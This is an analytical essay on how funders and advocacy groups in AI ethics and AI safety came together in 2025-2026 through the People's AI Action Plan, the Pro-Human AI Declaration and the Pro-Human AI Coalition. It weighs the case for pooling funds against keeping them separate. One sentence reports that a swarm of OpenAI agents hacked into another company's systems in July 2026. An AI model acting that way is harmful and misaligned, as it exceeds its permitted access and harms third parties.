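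Funders of both communities can take little credit for a vote that united almost the entire Senate. The threat also continued after the vote. In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and data privacy, objected that a new federal bill would often prevent states from protecting their residents. As long as Congress keeps considering such proposals, the two communities have a practical reason to be on the same side, regardless of who funds them.

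### The People's AI Action Plan

AI Now launched the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025, just before President Trump published his own AI plan. By AI Now's count, more than 90 organizations joined, including unions, climate groups, disability and tenant advocates, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society. No group that works mainly on AI safety joined.

The members wanted workers, teachers, patients and the communities most exposed to AI to decide where and how it is used, and to be able to rule out some AI technologies entirely. They left the concrete proposals to each organization. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, objected to hospitals treating patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI. Her objection overlaps with AI safety concerns about releasing systems before anyone knows what they will do, but Kennedy was concerned with companies cutting labor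 costs in hospitals today.

Some of the money for this alliance came before it formed and some came after. Omidyar Network had funded AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society in 2024. Humanity AI started three months after the plan, and in May 2026 its pooled fund made grants to six organizations for work that is clearly AI ethics. All six were already part of the plan. In this case the funders were mostly backing existing cooperation between AI ethics and other social movements.

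### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI made its main attempt at a broad alliance in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles for keeping AI under human control and its makers accountable. Some are standard AI safety, such as a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Others concern harm that has already happened. For example, companies would have to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and would be liable for defects.

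Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* how participants wrote the text in several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and several faith groups signed, as did the safety campaigns PauseAI and ControlAI. The individual signatories ranged from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now. Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive of Omidyar Network, and two of his senior colleagues, Anamitra Deb and David Hsu, also signed.

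AI Now itself is not among the listed organizations, nor are DAIR, Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League. But ten members of the People's AI Action Plan, about one in nine, signed as organizations. The table compares some groups whose donors are at least partly known.

| Organization | People's AI Action Plan | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Known donors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Yes | No | Omidyar Network, MacArthur, Humanity AI |
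| DAIR | Yes | No | Ford, Omidyar Network, Humanity AI |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | Omidyar Network, MacArthur, Humanity AI |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Yes | No | Ford, McGovern |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Yes | No | Humanity AI |
| TechEquity | Yes | Yes | Humanity AI |
| Demand Progress Education Fund | Yes | Yes | Omidyar Network, to a sister group |
| Encode | No | Yes | Tallinn |
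| Center for Humane Technology | No | Yes | Tallinn |

Three executives of Omidyar Network, which co-leads Humanity AI, endorsed the declaration, but of the six ethics organizations that Humanity AI's pool later funded, only TechEquity signed. This suggests that shared funders are not pulling the two communities together, because if they were, Omidyar Network's grantees should have been among the first to follow it. The pool made its grants two months after the declaration, so this is an imperfect test, but three of the five organizations that did not sign already had money from Omidyar Network.

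The text may have put some of them off. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing or the environment, which probably made the declaration easier for conservatives to sign and gave civil-rights researchers less reason to sign it. AI Now Institute also views the technology differently. Its report *Artificial Power* says that AI often does not work well even on its own terms, while much of the declaration is about systems that work too well. Some organizations may not have wanted to appear beside Bannon. FLI may also never have asked them.

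Signatures are equally poor evidence of commitment. The list of endorsers includes a sports photography website and a German network searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, and some names appear twice. Project Liberty Institute, a more substantial backer, noted when signing that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Public endorsements can show that leaders were willing to be seen together, but they are little evidence of whether their staff share research or what anyone would give up when the principles became a bill.

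The campaign's known funding came from the safety side. FLI, which received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, aimed at people who already felt AI's effects. A safety organization was paying to publicize present harms, the opposite of what critics had expected in 2023. However, FLI also coordinated the project, which gave it a large influence on which harms were covered.

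### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

More than 50 organizations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition on September 15, 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Project Liberty, the businessman Frank McCourt's effort to give people more control over their data, sits on the steering committee with Omidyar Network, FLI, Bengio's former institute Mila, and Ergo Impact, whose co-founder Max Henderson also helped start the coalition. Members include AI Safety Asia, the Atlantic Council and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which received money from Tallinn's fairness track.

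The Pro-Human AI Coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, build demand for better AI products and work with countries other than the United States and China. It also wants to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". For Omidyar Network, sitting on the steering committee goes further than signing a statement, because members have to agree on priorities. Committee membership does not establish whether or how much any of the five members contributes financially.

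The coalition grew out of the declaration. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had signed the declaration in March as president of Project Liberty Institute, and FLI's Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder. Omidyar Network's 2024 tax return lists no explicit AI safety grant, so its executives seem to have started campaigning with FLI before Omidyar funded much safety work. Shared funding therefore probably didn't cause the cooperation, though it may still result from it.

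FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" on the day of the launch. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported that the planned speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, who was also due to speak, told Curi that officials should make safety as important as innovation, and cited an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training.

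Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She warned that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Such a broad alliance is vulnerable to that kind of trade. Everyone at the assembly could demand human control of AI, but a legislator looking for votes might offer some of them what they wanted at the others' expense.

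### What else brought them together

The ethics and safety communities had a common opponent in the AI companies. In an April 2026 open letter, Tech Oversight (2026) and its allies asked politicians to refuse help from Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit on elections). They cited rising costs, harm to children, jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies. A safety campaigner could sign such a letter for a different reason, because the fund opposed candidates who wanted to regulate frontier AI.

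Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that Trump administration figures accused FLI of "doomerism" that would help China. In September Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which grouped opponents of data centers with people worried about extinction.

Faster AI progress also changed some minds. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. On September 12, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had joined those urging caution. Two days later, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare and belongs to the People's AI Action Plan. Its director, Evan Greer, wrote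 that nobody should trust the executives but that unregulated AI was an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

Greer was explicitly responding to the week's news, so recent events explain the statement much better than any grant does. Those events cannot explain the declaration, because FLI had published it six months earlier, and the coalition must have taken more than three days to organize.

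Public opinion had also moved in a direction that suited both communities. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In February polling by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reported in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence banned until proven safe. The first poll is better evidence, because FLI had respondents choose between opposing statements, and an advocacy group can word one to be more attractive than the other.

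*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a less flattering explanation: "doomsayers" failed to persuade people with talk of extinction, and messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children work better. This account partly fits FLI's advertisements, but not Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition for FLI's text that focuses on spying, addicted children and energy bills. Ekō, a campaign group, had joined the People's AI Action Plan a year earlier. It was already concerned with present harms when it took up FLI's declaration, so it did not need to adopt them as a message.

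All of these causes would have operated even if no foundation had funded both communities. Money still mattered because it paid for workshops, staff and advertisements. In the largest joint campaign, that money came mainly from FLI, a single organization on the safety side.

### The case for joining the work

Okezue Bell, a youth activist, made an early argument for cooperation in a statement to the US Senate's AI forums in 2023. He wrote that infighting between people concerned with long-term risk and people concerned with present justice had given Congress a "false choice". A legislator who hears one group dismiss the other can use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing, a danger Bengio has also warned about.

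FLI's leaders now argue that different AI harms share a cause. Aguirre blamed the race between companies for chatbots that harm children, coming job losses and the concentration of power. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Dawn that the declaration was the first clear alternative with such broad support. If they are right about the cause, a law that slowed the race would help with all of these harms.

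But many remedies are more specific. Slowing the development of superintelligence would not help a tenant whom an existing algorithm has wrongly rejected. AI Now also wants a broad alliance against the AI industry, but in *Artificial Power* it appeals to people who fight corporate consolidation, economic injustice and authoritarianism. AI safety advocates could arguably join on those terms, as FLI's talk of oligarchy and monopoly suggests, but they would be joining a campaign that other groups had defined.

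Other donors can also catch a funder's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical grants and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It was asking for more safety donors, not for ethics funders to share its decisions. Still, a foundation that knows discrimination law could well notice gaps that another technology donor would miss.

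### The case for keeping the money apart

Coefficient Giving also makes the best practical argument against pooling, which is that a group's donors affect its influence in policy work. It says conservative groups benefit from recognizably conservative funders, and European groups from European ones. It therefore usually advises other donors on their own grants instead of setting up central funds. A civil-rights group that lobbies on housing might likewise lose credibility with its allies if most of its money came from people known for worrying about rogue AI.

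Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want only a minority of their budgets to come from any single donor. A second donor's grant can therefore add twice its own amount to a group's budget. If a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, a $400,000 grant from a civil-rights foundation lets it accept another $400,000 from Good Ventures. If the foundation stops giving, the group has to replace it or give up both grants. The limit protects the group's independence, but the foundation may also find that its money has doubled a budget it has little control over.

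Specialization is another reason for separate programs. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) draws on interviews with 11 foundations that had not joined this pooled fund, which mostly supports work on rights and democracy. At one, the leaders feared that technology grants would "dilute" their existing work. At another, a trustee was interested in AI but the staff found the field too technical. The fund replied that foundations need social scientists more than computer scientists to understand AI's effects on society, and can hire consultants for the rest. That is a good answer for a grant on how AI affects migrants, but a less convincing one for choosing between two methods of detecting deception in a language model, where a foundation without experts would have to rely almost entirely on its consultants.

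In the same interviews, foundations that hesitated to pool their money still liked the idea of combined grants to help their grantees collaborate. Such grants would keep each donor's budget separate while paying for the kind of shared project missing from most funders' lists.

Separate funders may also protect dissent. When the fund surveyed its grantees about their finances, it had to promise not to show the answers to its partner foundations, because the grantees were afraid they would lose grants if they spoke openly. Two thirds of the grantees received money from at least one of those partners. The survey was about budgets rather than AI safety, but an organization that is nervous about describing its finances will probably also hesitate to attack its donor's other grantees. Fewer public attacks among grantees of the same foundation could therefore mean that they get along better or that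 they have become more careful.

### The case for refusing the other side's money

Some critics in AI ethics object to any influence by AI safety's donors. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew out of a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and has roots in eugenics. Bell similarly alleged in his Senate statement that some leading figures in effective altruism had ties to racism and that such thinking could affect how AI develops. An organization that believes this would have good reason to refuse money from donors linked to the movement, even for a project it liked, because the grant could make the donor look more respectable.

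Bell nevertheless thought the conflict between the communities was a false choice. One can distrust a movement's leaders and still agree with its members about a particular danger. Refusing money also has a drawback, because safety funders now have far more of it, and an ethics organization that turns them down leaves them to decide alone what "safety" includes.

Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million for the organization, more than 30 times its yearly budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status. She declined because she wanted there to be AI experts with no financial stake in the technology's commercial success. EleutherAI did accept grants from donors in both the AI ethics and AI safety communities, so she seems to have worried more about the terms of the money than about its source.

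European groups were stricter about taking money from companies. Only one of the European fund's grantees reported receiving corporate donations. But philanthropic money does not guarantee independence. The same survey found that grantees relied heavily on a few foundations, and several worried about what would happen if those foundations changed their strategies.

Omidyar Network has continued to criticize the industry while holding shares in Anthropic. It supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. These actions are to its credit, but both targeted Anthropic's competitors. A serious complaint about Anthropic from a grantee would be a harder test of its independence.

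### Disputes in late 2026

The distraction argument has returned, now aimed at AI executives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, wrote that they talk about apocalypse to hold off government and to hide their reluctance to regulate themselves. Barrett, who co-wrote a 2023 New York University report on generative AI, recommended starting with the dangers people already face, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. He thought that small steps now would also prepare governments to shut AI systems down later if they had to.

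He was more sympathetic to the idea of catastrophic risk than many critics were in 2023, writing "by all means, let's put safety first". But he also endorsed computer scientist Cal Newport's view that the executives' belief in superintelligence is too alarmist and conveniently relieves them of responsibility. Many AI safety researchers hold much the same belief without running a company, so they could reasonably feel mocked too.

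Barrett's best point was that Amodei could slow down his own company without waiting for a treaty. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. That is a fair argument for common rules, but it does not excuse a company from taking the many precautions that would put it at little disadvantage.

Public Citizen, which signed both the People's AI Action Plan and FLI's declaration, was angrier. It called the companies' hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting" and said that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also needs binding rules. This is close to FLI's position. People in AI ethics were angry at FLI in 2023, but they now more often direct their anger at the companies, and a group can do this without leaving an alliance with safety campaigners.

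Open models remain a more direct source of conflict. In August 2026 Fight for the Future reluctantly agreed with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that open-source AI deserved defending, and called it vital for preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything. A month later Greer asked Congress not to undermine open models when it regulated the industry. FLI's declaration would require human operators to be able to shut down any powerful AI system promptly. Users of an open model can each switch off their own copy, but the developer cannot switch off everyone's. Whether the two positions are compatible depends on who counts as the operator, which the Pro-Human AI Coalition will have to settle if it wants its systems to be both safe and open.
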